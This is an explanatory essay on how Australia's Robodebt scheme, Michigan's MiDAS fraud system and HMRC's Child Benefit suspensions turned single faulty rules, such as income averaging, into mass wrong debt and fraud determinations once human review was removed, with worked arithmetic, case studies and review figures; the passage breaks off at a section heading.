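# How Removing Human Bottlenecks Lets One Error Cause Mass Harm

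## What turns one mistake into thousands of wrong decisions?

Benefit agencies and tax offices make very large numbers of decisions about individuals, such as whether a person qualifies for a payment, was overpaid last year, or made a fraudulent claim. Each of these official decisions about one person is a determination. For a long time, staff hours limited how many determinations an office could make, and this limit is the human bottleneck. During the 2010s and 2020s, several governments raised or removed it in parts of their welfare systems. In some cases, a single faulty assumption then produced thousands of wrong determinations, until complaints, press reports or courts forced a halt.

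From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, that compared tax records with the earnings benefit recipients had declared. The department often calculated debts by income averaging, which spreads a person's pay for a long period evenly across the fortnights in it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, in its *Report* (2023), put the eventual cost at A$746 million in refunds to some 381,000 people and A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts.

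Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to identify benefit fraud and set the penalties. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a later review of about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015, in which staff reversed about 47.5 percent of the cases they reviewed in the first months of 2017.

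In 2024, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, ran a pilot in which it suspended Child Benefit payments to parents whose flight records suggested they had left the country. It began a much larger rollout in August 2025. By October it had suspended 23,794 claims in that rollout, and it later cleared 59% of those claimants as eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

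None of these programmes used a model trained on examples. The Commission described Robodebt as a set of "extremely rigid" coded business rules that stayed in place until a person changed them (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). Elea Wurth, the Deloitte partner who made a technical study for the Commission, found that Robodebt used no artificial intelligence, only "relatively basic" automation (The New Daily, *Department withheld robodebt advice*, 2023). MiDAS also applied fixed rules to mismatched records. The Child Benefit programme checked whether the travel data showed an absence of twelve weeks or more.

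### One case, from match to recovery

A case of this kind begins with a data match, which compares two sets of records and flags people whose entries disagree. Suppose an Australian drew unemployment benefit for part of a year and worked for the rest. The tax office holds the total her employer reported. Centrelink, the department's benefits programme, holds the earnings she declared each fortnight. The two may disagree because she declared too little. They may also disagree when she declared everything correctly, because the employer could report one sum for the whole financial year, while her entitlement depended on her earnings in each fortnight.

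Before Robodebt, a compliance officer took over at this point. The officer read her file and asked her whether she could explain the difference. If that did not settle it, the officer required her employer to supply more exact pay details. Any of these steps could close the case. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the office that investigates complaints against Australian agencies, records that about a fifth of cases ended without a debt after the department contacted the recipient. The officer decided whether Centrelink had paid her too much, and by how much, only after making these enquiries.

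Robodebt took the officer out of most of this sequence. Software sent the letter about the mismatch. The recipient had to find the payslips, sometimes for work she had done five years before, and the department stopped using its legal power to ask employers. If she did not answer, the system filled the gap with averaged income and raised a debt, whereas under the old procedure an officer would still have had to contact her employer.

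Next comes a notice stating what the person owes, which is often the first she hears of the matter. The notice can also fail to reach her without anyone at the agency knowing. Michigan's unemployment agency found Teddy Broe ineligible in July 2014. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), he missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. He first wrote to contest the decision in April 2015. The agency took his tax refunds in May, initially rejected his appeal as late, and decided in his favour that November.

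The state can collect money from people before it resolves their appeals, as it did with Grant Bauserman, for whom the case is named. On December 3, 2014, the agency sent him two notices saying that he had not been eligible for the benefits he drew in 2013 and 2014 and that he had deliberately misled it. The agency said he owed $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested on time through the agency's website. The agency forwarded the protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. On June 16, 2015, with the protest still unresolved, the agency intercepted his tax refund. On September 30, almost ten months after the notices, it declared its own decisions "null and void" and returned the money.

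Recovery in Australia needed little staff time either. Current recipients had 28 days to agree on a repayment plan before deductions from their benefits began automatically, and software generated the vast majority of the orders that took money from tax refunds and bank accounts, the Royal Commission found. In 2023 it recommended that the agency not start or continue recovery while a person is disputing the debt, unless a law expressly allows it. A wrong determination would then cost the person less while she contested it, though the rule would not make determinations more accurate.

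### The arithmetic of scale

Caseworkers also make mistakes, but usually not all the same one. A common error is a fault in a shared rule, dataset or model that affects every case of the same kind in the same way. The difference matters even when the error rate is the same. Suppose an office gets one decision in five wrong. If the mistakes are independent, every claimant has a one-in-five risk, and a second, equally careless officer would get the same case wrong only one time in five. If a common error is the cause, a particular fifth of claimants, such as those with irregular earnings, get a wrong result every time, and checking their cases again under the same rule repeats every mistake.

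The number of people such an error reaches depends on how many cases the agency takes on, which depends heavily on marginal cost, the amount the agency spends to process one more case. Centrelink's data matches had been flagging roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk scores. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the department could not afford to work through the rest by hand. With the process online, it planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17. Marginal cost fell partly because the new process took less labour and partly because it shifted labour to recipients, who now had to collect the evidence and whose hours do not appear in an agency's budget.

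The number of wrong decisions also depends on how long the error runs. The correction lag is the time between the first wrong decision and when the system stops making them. For Robodebt, the lag was a little over three years, counting only from the full online launch in September 2016 to November 19, 2019, when the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) dates the end of automatic fraud decisions to August 2015, roughly two years after the earliest of the cases the agency later reviewed. HMRC stopped opening new Child Benefit enquiries about three months after its rollout began.

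The lag ends when new errors stop, which can be long before anyone puts the old ones right. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that it was January 2024 before a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people falsely accused of fraud.

These quantities fit together in an accounting identity:

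wrong decisions = decisions per week × share wrong × weeks until stopped

If an office's staff make 400 decisions a week and get 20% of them wrong, they will have made 800 wrong decisions by the time someone notices and stops the practice after 10 weeks. A system with the same error rate that makes 20,000 decisions a week for 100 weeks would make 400,000 wrong decisions. That is five hundred times as many, because the system makes fifty times as many decisions each week and runs ten times as long.

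| Invented case | Decisions per week | Share wrong | Weeks until stopped | Wrong decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staffed office | 400 | 20% | 10 | 800 |
| Fast system | 20,000 | 20% | 100 | 400,000 |
| Fast system, far more accurate | 20,000 | 2% | 100 | 40,000 |
| Fast system, stopped early | 20,000 | 20% | 10 | 40,000 |

The shares and durations are made up, but the volumes are close to real ones. Twenty thousand investigations a year is about 400 a week, and the Royal Commission found that Robodebt was sending out 20,000 notifications a week soon after its full launch. (A notification is not yet a debt, so the comparison is rough.)

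Because the terms multiply, cutting the error rate tenfold reduces harm as much as cutting the correction lag tenfold, as the last two rows show. Through accuracy alone, the fast system would have to reduce its share of wrong decisions from 20% to 0.04%, or one in 2,500, to do no more damage in 100 weeks than the staffed office did in 10. A new system can wrong five hundred times as many people as the staff did, even if the agency is right that it is no less accurate.

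The identity treats weekly volume as constant, but agencies usually start small and speed up, so a calculation with real figures has to count each week separately. According to the National Audit Office's weekly counts, HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks of its rollout and over 21,000 in the next six. The busiest week, with 5,240 new enquiries, began on October 20, when HMRC already knew it needed to act. While volume is rising, a week's delay at the end does far more harm than a week's delay at the start.

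The share of decisions that are wrong is the hardest term to measure, because someone has to re-examine cases to find it and the result depends on what counts as wrong. A reasonable test is whether a decision would hold up after a full review of the facts and the law. By that test, HMRC made wrong decisions about the Child Benefit claimants it later cleared, even though it meant the suspensions to be provisional and expected them to affect some eligible people. The identity also gives every error the same weight, so a few weeks without Child Benefit counts the same as a false finding of fraud with a $19,910 bill.

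### Three changes that pass for one

Critics and defenders of these programmes both tend to use "automation" for three separate changes: automating a step, removing the limit on volume, and removing the person who could object. An agency can make any of these changes without the others, and they affect different terms of the identity.

Automating a step does not necessarily change any of the terms. The Australian department had been matching data by computer since 1991, long before Robodebt. In the years before the scheme, software listed the discrepancies and staff chose which to pursue. Investigations stayed near 20,000 a year because each still needed an officer's time.

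The limit on volume can disappear even while people still do the work. From July 2015, a year before the online system opened, Centrelink staff followed by hand the procedure that software later carried out. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that they took on 100,000 discrepancies in that phase, five times the old annual figure. They could work at that pace largely because each case now required less checking. If a recipient did not respond, staff could raise a debt based on the tax office's figure without contacting the employer. The limit had therefore depended at least as much on how much checking each case required as on whether people or software did it.

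Removing the person who could object affects the share of decisions that are wrong, because an officer who looks into a case can catch the error in it. It probably also lengthens the correction lag, because an officer who sees the same odd result thirty times in a month can report a pattern, while a claimant who sees only her own letter cannot. But having a person in the process does not guarantee that anyone can object. HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not an automated process, made each decision to suspend Child Benefit. By then it had dropped an early check of payroll records that would have shown many claimants still at work in Britain, because it was relying on temporary staff and judged the check too complicated for them. Those staff could act on a case but no longer had the evidence that would have given them a reason to stop. In Australia, a Centrelink worker who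 went to the press in January 2017 alleged that officers "are not allowed to check the results" against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied, according to a summary that the Royal Commission reproduced.

Michigan made all three changes together. Until August 2015 a computer both identified fraud and assessed the penalty, so officers' working hours did not limit the number of findings, and no officer judged a finding before the bill went out. A review of Bauserman's documents cleared him, but only after the agency had taken his tax refund.

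## How did Robodebt turn one assumption about income into mass debt?

Robodebt's central rule was to average a person's earnings across fortnights. Under Australia's Social Security Act, a person's benefit depended on her earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office could usually tell the Department of Human Services only how much an employer had paid her in total and when the job began and ended. The department divided the total by the number of fortnights between those dates, then calculated the benefit she should have received if she had earned exactly that amount in each one. This method suits someone on a steady wage, but many people who claim benefits don't have one, and people often claim because a job has just ended.

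### A false debt, worked through

The person in this example is invented and the benefit rates are simplified. She earns A$1,600 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the financial year. Her job then ends, and for the other 13 fortnights she receives a benefit and truthfully declares no earnings. Her payment would fall by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight. Since she earns nothing while on the benefit, she is entitled to the full payment in all 13 of those fortnights. She receives it and owes nothing.

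Her employer, however, reports the job as lasting all year.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for the year | 13 × A$1,600 | A$20,800 |
| Average per fortnight | A$20,800 ÷ 26 | A$800 |
| Average above the A$100 allowance | A$800 − A$100 | A$700 |
| "Overpaid" in each benefit fortnight | A$700 × 0.5 | A$350 |
| False debt | A$350 × 13 | A$4,550 |

The annual total is correct to the dollar, but averaging moved half her wages from the months she worked to the months she was on benefit. Her lower averaged income in the first half of the year does not offset this, because she drew no benefit then. If she did not answer the department's letters, the system would also add a 10% recovery fee, bringing her bill to A$5,005.

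With the right end date, the software would have spread her pay over 13 fortnights instead of 26, found no income in the benefit period and raised no debt. But the dates employers reported were often too imprecise for this. The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes a student who works two weeks in each holiday break, which an employer may report as one continuous job. Students are also vulnerable because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, so a single tax year can include both months of study and months of full-time work, as the social policy professor Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

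Even with correct employment dates, averaging can produce a false debt for a casual worker whose shifts vary. Mr S, who complained to the Ombudsman, had worked as a casual security guard and said he claimed benefits only for periods when he had no work. The system spread his wages across the whole period of employment, including those gaps, and billed him A$3,777.43. After he supplied more detail, the department reduced the debt to zero.

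Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Suppose someone on benefit earns nothing one fortnight and A$200 the next. Under the simplified rates, they should lose A$50 from the second payment. Averaging puts A$100 in each fortnight, which is within the allowance, so they lose nothing. The Ombudsman found that some people did gain from averaging. But for a person who is on benefit throughout, the gain under these rates cannot exceed A$50 a fortnight, whereas the woman in the earlier example is billed A$350 for each fortnight on benefit. The large errors against recipients come from wages earned off benefit, which are common among people who move in and out of work.

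When the Ombudsman asked whether the department had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, the department said it had not.

### How a last resort became the default

The department told the Ombudsman that it had used averaging since the early 1980s. But its internal guidelines allowed staff to rely on an annual figure only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding out what the person had actually earned. Before Robodebt began, the guidelines also warned that averaging over 12 months would give a wrong result for someone who had worked only part of the year and was due the full benefit for the rest, as happens in the worked example.

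According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Royal Commission found that staff seldom averaged income before the scheme. When they did, the recipient had usually agreed and other information suggested that the result was reliable. If a woman confirms that she worked the same hours all year, dividing her annual pay by 26 is a reasonable way to estimate her fortnightly income. Robodebt used the same calculation without requiring that confirmation.

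In June 2014, staff in the department's compliance branch, who were under pressure to pursue more cases, proposed using averaged tax data far more widely. An internal analysis that year compared debts calculated by averaging with debts staff had calculated by hand, and the amounts differed in just over 95% of cases. That figure includes differences of any size in either direction, so it does not mean that 95% of people would have been overcharged. It does show that averaging was a poor substitute for calculating debts by hand.

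The Department of Social Services, a separate department responsible for the legislation, also objected. Its lawyers advised in 2014 that a debt calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. The Commission found that officials at Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from a briefing for the minister. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 also left out averaging, and it included an assurance that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. The Commission judged this likely to mislead any minister who did not know the proposal's history. It concluded that averaging, as used in the scheme, "neither produced accurate results nor complied with" the income rules in the Act.

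Whiteford, who analysed departmental data for the Commission, had criticised the practice in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

### Who had to find the payslips

The false debt in the example would not stand if anyone found out when she stopped working. Under the old process, a compliance officer would have asked her and then, if necessary, her employer, and had legal powers to back both requests. If she was still on benefit, she could lose the payment for ignoring a notice to produce payslips.

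The department replaced that process in two stages:

| | Manual process before July 2015 | Interim manual process from July 2015 | Online Compliance Intervention, July 2016 to January 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who dealt with the recipient | A compliance officer | A compliance officer, if she rang after getting a letter | Software, by letter and online form |
| Who obtained pay details from the employer | The officer, if she could not supply them | The recipient | The recipient |
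| What happened if nobody replied | The officer went to the employer, and averaged only as a last resort | The officer averaged the tax data | Software averaged the tax data and issued any resulting debt notice |

In the interim process, anyone who responded spoke to an officer who could hear their explanation and enter the correct data. The Online Compliance Intervention, the system most people mean by Robodebt, replaced that conversation with a set of web pages. The Ombudsman thought the project's managers had failed to see how much speaking to an officer mattered.

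People who did not respond to the department's letter could end up with an averaged income. The department had reason to expect that many would not respond, since about 60% of the people in its 2015 pilot had not. The online system sent the letter to the person's government web account or last known address and allowed 21 days for a response. Many of the people it selected had left the benefit system years earlier and had since moved house. Until January 20, 2017, the letter did not give the compliance team's phone number.

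Confirming the department's figure could have the same result. The letter asked people to "confirm" their income information, and the figure on the screen was often the correct annual total. Mr S accepted it for that reason, and the system then spread the total evenly across fortnights. Neither the letter nor the web pages had clearly explained that this would happen. A person could declare her earnings correctly at the time, truthfully confirm the tax office's figure years later, and still receive a false debt. If she entered her pay for only some fortnights, the system spread the rest of the annual total over the others.

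People who understood the problem still had to produce the evidence. The scheme covered income as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The tax office required people with simple affairs to keep records for two years, and when the online system opened, the department's website told people to keep employment records for six months. Some employers had closed, and others had changed owners or payroll systems.

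Ms H, who also complained to the Ombudsman, had a case similar to the worked example. She left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed benefit. Tax data showed her working for that business for the whole financial year, and in 2016 the system billed her A$5,874.53. She could not get payslips because the business had changed hands several times. Centrelink staff told her she was responsible for contacting the employer, although Centrelink had done so in December 2010 and its file showed that she had stopped work there on November 26. In January 2017, staff reassessed the case by hand and reduced the debt to zero.

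Her case also shows that involving a person did not guarantee a correct result. A compliance officer had looked at her file in November 2016 and wrongly decided that she had worked there all year.

Six of the Ombudsman's case studies give the debt before and after staff reassessed it:

| Complainant | Debt first raised | Debt after reassessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ms H | A$5,874.53 | A$0 |
| Ms C | A$4,386.09 | A$507.55 |
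| Mr S | A$3,777.43 | A$0 |
| Ms G | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 |
| Ms D | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 |
| Ms B | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 |

The department first demanded A$20,597 from these six people and later reduced the total to about A$1,717. They had all complained, and the Ombudsman chose their cases to illustrate problems, so the proportion does not represent debts in general. The cases do show that even when someone owed money, the department could demand several times the correct amount.

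About 20% of the people who received initial letters in the second half of 2016 had no debt, a figure both sides used in the public argument. Critics called it an error rate. The department rejected that term and the Ombudsman agreed, reasoning that the letters only asked people to explain a discrepancy and that the old process had cleared a similar share. The objection is fair, but the figure doesn't show whether the other 80% had correct debts. That group included people like Ms D, whose debt was nearly seven times too high, and people who never replied and so never had the chance to correct anything.

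### Three names, one calculation

From February 2017 the department fixed much of what the Ombudsman had criticised. It sent first letters by registered post, allowed 28 days from receipt, accepted bank statements and involved a member of staff before an averaged figure became a debt. It suspended averaging until August for people who had received a letter but not finished their review. It also renamed the scheme, and Services Australia, as the department is now called, lists the Online Compliance Intervention, Employment Income Confirmation and Check and Update Past Income as successive versions of the same programme.

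Under the second of these names, about 48% of the people who got an initial letter ended up without a debt, according to the Attorney-General's Department. Some of the rise from 20% probably reflects false debts under the earlier process, since people now had a better chance to explain themselves. But the department had also started with the cases its risk scores ranked highest, so the later ones were less likely to involve a real debt under any process.

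The department resumed averaging and used it in roughly 52% to 66% of the debts it calculated across the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20. The new staff step had made the scheme less automated, but the scheme still relied on the same assumption about income.

### What the big numbers count

The department planned 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, more than double the number of discrepancies that arose in a year, because it had been storing old matches since 2010–11 and now meant to work through all of them. That averages about 15,000 a week. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, announced a rate of 20,000 a week, which would be just over a million a year.

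Those figures count letters and reviews. According to data the department gave the Commonwealth Ombudsman, 126,571 people received a debt notice from the online system in 2016. Nearly all of them must have received it after the full launch in September, at a rate of about 7,000 to 8,500 a week. This is consistent with the minister's figure, because some letters led to no debt and those sent late in the year had not yet led to an outcome. Even at the lower rate, the system billed more people in three weeks than the 20,000 or so whom staff had once investigated in a year.

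The totals for the whole scheme are harder to reconcile. When the government released the Commission's findings in July 2023, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the scheme had unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against some 526,000 people. At the same event, recorded in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the government services minister, Bill Shorten, spoke of 433,000 people identified in the Federal Court and "tens of thousands of others". The 526,000 figure therefore seems to include both the court's group and people outside it. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives a third figure, 381,000, which covers only those from whom the government wrongly took money.

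| Number | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 783,000 | Interventions planned for 2016–17 | Commonwealth Ombudsman |
| 126,571 | People sent debt notices by the online system in 2016 | Commonwealth Ombudsman |
| 526,000 | People against whom the scheme unlawfully raised debts | Department of Social Services |
| 433,000 | People identified in the Federal Court case | Department of Social Services |
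| 381,000 | People who had paid and were owed refunds | AAP |

The sums of money also appear to overlap, with the A$746 million in refunds forming part of the A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts. Shorten described A$1.7 billion as debt that the government had "either written off or refunded". If so, about A$1 billion was debt that people never paid. The average refund was a little under A$2,000.

### What it did to people

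A$2,000 is a lot for someone living on benefits to find within weeks. The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that recipients took out loans, sold their cars or used up their savings to pay debts they did not owe. Ms G got her debt notice a few days before she gave birth. She emailed the department in November 2016 asking for an explanation, and an officer tried once to reach her and failed. On December 2, while her newborn was ill, the system automatically passed her debt to a collection agency because she had not arranged to pay. After she eventually supplied payslips, the department cut the debt by almost four-fifths.

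Ms C had been studying and working for several casual employers. After a collection agency demanded A$4,386.09, she agreed to pay A$500 immediately and A$80 a week. In January 2017, she wrote to the social services minister that she had missed shifts because she spent hours on the phone to Centrelink, had lost her job because of stress, and was having suicidal thoughts. Two weeks later, staff reassessed the debt at A$507.55.

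The government's powers over debtors grew while the scheme ran. Legislation passed in late 2016 removed a six-year limit on recovering social security debts and allowed the department to stop some debtors from leaving the country. In 2018 the government widened the use of interest charges. That June, the new human services minister, Michael Keenan, approved travel bans for people with Robodebt debts and wrote, "We can go harder with this measure." The Commission found that when some recipients complained publicly, Tudge used their information in the media to discourage criticism. It called this an abuse of power.

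Several people died by suicide after the department pursued them, and the Commission had no doubt that despair over the scheme had led some people to take their own lives. Two mothers gave evidence about their sons' deaths, and the Commission knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from a discrepancy letter. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Commission was confident that there were others. Services Australia could not say how many, and the Commission accepted that nobody could reliably count them.

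The department tried to keep vulnerable people out of the automated process by relying on markers in their files, but it had designed those markers to show whether a jobseeker might struggle to meet the conditions of a benefit. Someone who became ill after leaving benefits might have no marker. The system also did not reliably identify vulnerable people still known to the department. Rhys Cauzzo, one of the men who died, had no marker, although the department had learned in September 2015 that he suffered from anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts.

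### The final bill

Ministers had expected the scheme to save A$4.7 billion, according to AAP. The Commission put the actual savings at A$406.2 million, less than a tenth of that. It estimated that the government had spent A$971.4 million on setting up, running, suspending and winding back the scheme, for a net cost of A$565.2 million. It said there were also real losses to the wider economy and society, but did not try to measure them.

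Part of the overspending came from the human work that the online system was supposed to replace. So many people needed help that the department had to bring in large numbers of short-term and labour-hire staff. The promised savings were also based on overestimates of the number and size of the debts.

At first, recipients got little beyond their own money back. Most of the 2020 class action settlement, often reported as A$1.2 billion, was refunds and cancelled debts. The new money was A$112 million, paid as a form of interest, or about A$260 each if spread evenly over the 433,000 people in the court case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, after lawyers for the group reopened the case using evidence from the Royal Commission. That takes the net cost past A$1 billion. The two compensation payments total A$587 million, more than the scheme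 ever saved.

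## How did Michigan's unemployment system make false fraud findings without an investigator?

Michigan's unemployment agency used income averaging, as Robodebt did, but accused people of fraud where Robodebt sent them a bill. From October 2013 to August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, could issue these accusations without anyone at the agency looking at the case.

FAST Enterprises, a software company, built MiDAS to replace a 30-year-old mainframe, and CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, managed the project. One aim, according to Charette in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, was to cut costs by eliminating more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015) reports that the workforce shrank by roughly a third around the time of the launch. Yet the agency established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times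 its yearly average, according to Kruth (2015) in *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent*. The smaller staff could hardly have investigated them all.

### From a mismatch to a finding of fraud

A case began when a claimant's account of her work or earnings differed from her employer's. Steve Gray, an advocate who directed the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Project, told Michigan Public (2015) that the system then assumed only the claimant could be committing fraud. Employers had a reason to contest claims, because a tax on employers funded most of the benefits.

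MiDAS could also create a mismatch where none existed. Claimants reported their earnings by the week, but employers often reported wages by the quarter. Five claimants later sued over the system. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, summarises their allegation that MiDAS averaged a quarter's income over all its weeks, even if a claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. The agency called this "income spreading".

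Metro Times describes one such case, in which an information technology specialist it calls Sue started a job on February 14, 2014. The agency demanded that she repay about $2,200 in benefits and pay $9,000 in penalties. Her lawyer showed a judge that the agency's computer had divided her pay for January to March by 13, the number of weeks in the quarter, and so attributed wages to her for six weeks before she was hired. Her employer's representative confirmed the start date, and the judge dismissed the fraud claim.

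*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the next steps more fully, drawing on evidence both sides had gathered. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer if she had chosen online correspondence and 14 if she used the mail. If she did not answer in time, the system recorded that she had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also produced a finding of fraud, even if she indicated that she had not meant to give false information. MiDAS usually made these findings at night.

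The agency wrote the rules as "logic trees", in which each answer leads to another question or a result, and FAST coded them. An overpayment is fraud only if the claimant intended to deceive, and the court found that MiDAS had no programming that could determine this. The rules treated a failure to reply as proof of intent, even though a claimant might have moved or never seen the questionnaire. A claimant who did not reply could end up with a false income, as in Australia, and also with an official finding that she had lied about it.

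CSG had recommended a less automatic process, in which the system would only recommend a decision and an examiner would review it, although an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. CSG did propose spreading earnings when the employer had not responded and the claimant had given no credible figures. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh. But it wanted the questionnaire to say plainly that it concerned fraud and how much money was at stake. The agency's new form did neither. Unlike the old form, it also left out the facts behind the accusation and a warning that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

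### Notices people never saw

A state lawyer told a court that MiDAS had also re-examined claims going back six years before its launch, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. Many people the agency accused had therefore stopped drawing benefits long before, so they had little reason to check an online benefits account or tell the agency that they had moved.

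After a finding, MiDAS issued the claimant three notices. Two had the same title and form number, but one explained why the agency thought it had overpaid her, and the other accused her of misleading the agency without explaining why it believed she had done so on purpose. The third listed what she owed. She had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that she could appeal later if she had a good reason. If she did nothing, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then moved to intercept her tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

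David Vela, an electrician, learned of his fraud finding when a quarter of his pay began to disappear each week. Kruth reports that the agency had sent the notice to the wrong address two years earlier. It refused to stop taking the money before his hearing, where a judge cleared him. George Patterson, a millwright who had recorded every benefit payment in a ledger, paid a lawyer $2,000 he had saved for taxes and won his appeal against an $18,000 bill. In June 2015 he received another fraud finding for the same period of unemployment.

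Some claimants had a better chance to respond than their complaint suggested. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, had chosen email notices and admitted periodically deleting messages from the agency. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for two agency officials whom she and three others had sued. The opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* on FindLaw, notes that the agency had sent all four plaintiffs questionnaires and notices months or years before it took any money. The court did not decide whether those forms met the constitutional standard for fair notice or whether the fraud findings were correct.

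The unsupported inference about intent greatly increased what people owed. A person found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of twice the overpayment, or four times the overpayment if it was $500 or more. The agency told Cahoo that she had been overpaid $7,095 because she had quit her job, and it added a penalty of $28,380. Even if the agency was right about the overpayment, four-fifths of what it demanded depended on its claim that she had meant to deceive it. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* reports that the legislature later reduced the penalty to 100% of the overpayment.

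The agency recorded that Khadija Cole had earned exactly $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks from April 5 to June 28, 2014. The court treated the identical figures as evidence of income spreading, though a steady salary could also produce them. Cole did not answer the questionnaires and said she had never received them. MiDAS calculated an overpayment of $362 a week, or $4,706 in all, and added a fourfold penalty of $18,824.

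### Records missing from the new system

Some claimants had given the agency the right information, but MiDAS did not have it. In 2017 the Detroit Free Press investigated the move from the mainframe to MiDAS, and Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reprints its findings. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, accurately reported that he had quit his job in August 2013, and the agency denied him benefits for that reason. MiDAS went online less than two months later, and the agency then accused him of fraud. At his hearing in April 2014, the agency's representative conceded that he had not committed fraud. The newspaper concluded that MiDAS could not have had access to his report.

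A CSG report from May 2014 describes agency staff struggling with earnings cases transferred from the mainframe because the original documents were often no longer available. Some records could not be recovered even through the old system. In May 2015, a supervisor at the state's hearing office sent one appeal back because the agency could not re-create the disputed decision.

New documents could go missing too. Nathan Gazza faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in a separate document system that MiDAS could not read. A judge reversed the fraud finding against him in January 2015. His case shows how a data fault could subject claimants who had sent in information to the agency's rules for people who did not respond.

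The Free Press could not determine which records the move had damaged, and agency officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem. The appeal decisions show that missing data produced false findings, but not how many.

### What the state's review found

The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had the automatic fraud decisions switched off around August 2015. She did so because staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a later opinion in the same lawsuit, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, March 2021). Charette puts the end in September 2015, when the US Department of Labor wrote to Moffett-Massey that an automated system may not make a fraud determination. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that nobody had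 acted on his advice.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then re-examined its old findings in two rounds and published the full results in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review covered 62,784 cases, involving 49,910 people, in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) gives the total number of reversals.

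| How the agency classed the case | Cases | Share reversed | Reversals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All reviewed cases | 62,784 | 70% | 43,928 |

(The approximate figures come from rounded percentages, so they do not add up exactly to the total.)

For the whole period, 70% is the better figure for MiDAS's error rate, though many accounts give 93%. The higher figure comes from the first round, in 2016, which covered 22,427 cases, all decided by computer alone. The headline of Michigan Public's *State review* applied it to the state's fraud findings in general, and Kohl applies it to more than 60,000 of them.

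The 93% covers only the first batch of 22,427 computer-only cases. If those cases are part of the final 40,195, the agency must have reversed about 75% of the other 17,800 or so to reach 85% overall. The first batch evidently had a higher share of false findings than the rest, though the agency did not explain why in its statement.

These rates have an advantage over figures from appeals because they cover people who never complained. But a reversal does not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. They might still owe the overpayment, but not the penalty.

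In other cases the agency could not show that there had been an overpayment, though some of the claimants may have hidden earnings. In May 2017, about halfway through its review of the cases with some staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72% of the 6,872 reversals so far to the practice of spreading wages over a quarter. The Department of Labor had by then disallowed this practice, so reviewers reversed the findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which many did not. The reviewers therefore counted missing information in the claimant's favour, whereas MiDAS had counted it against her.

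The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In the May figures, only 13% of the reversed cases involved a refund, partly because the agency had not yet collected any penalty money in most of them.

### Did investigators halve the error rate?

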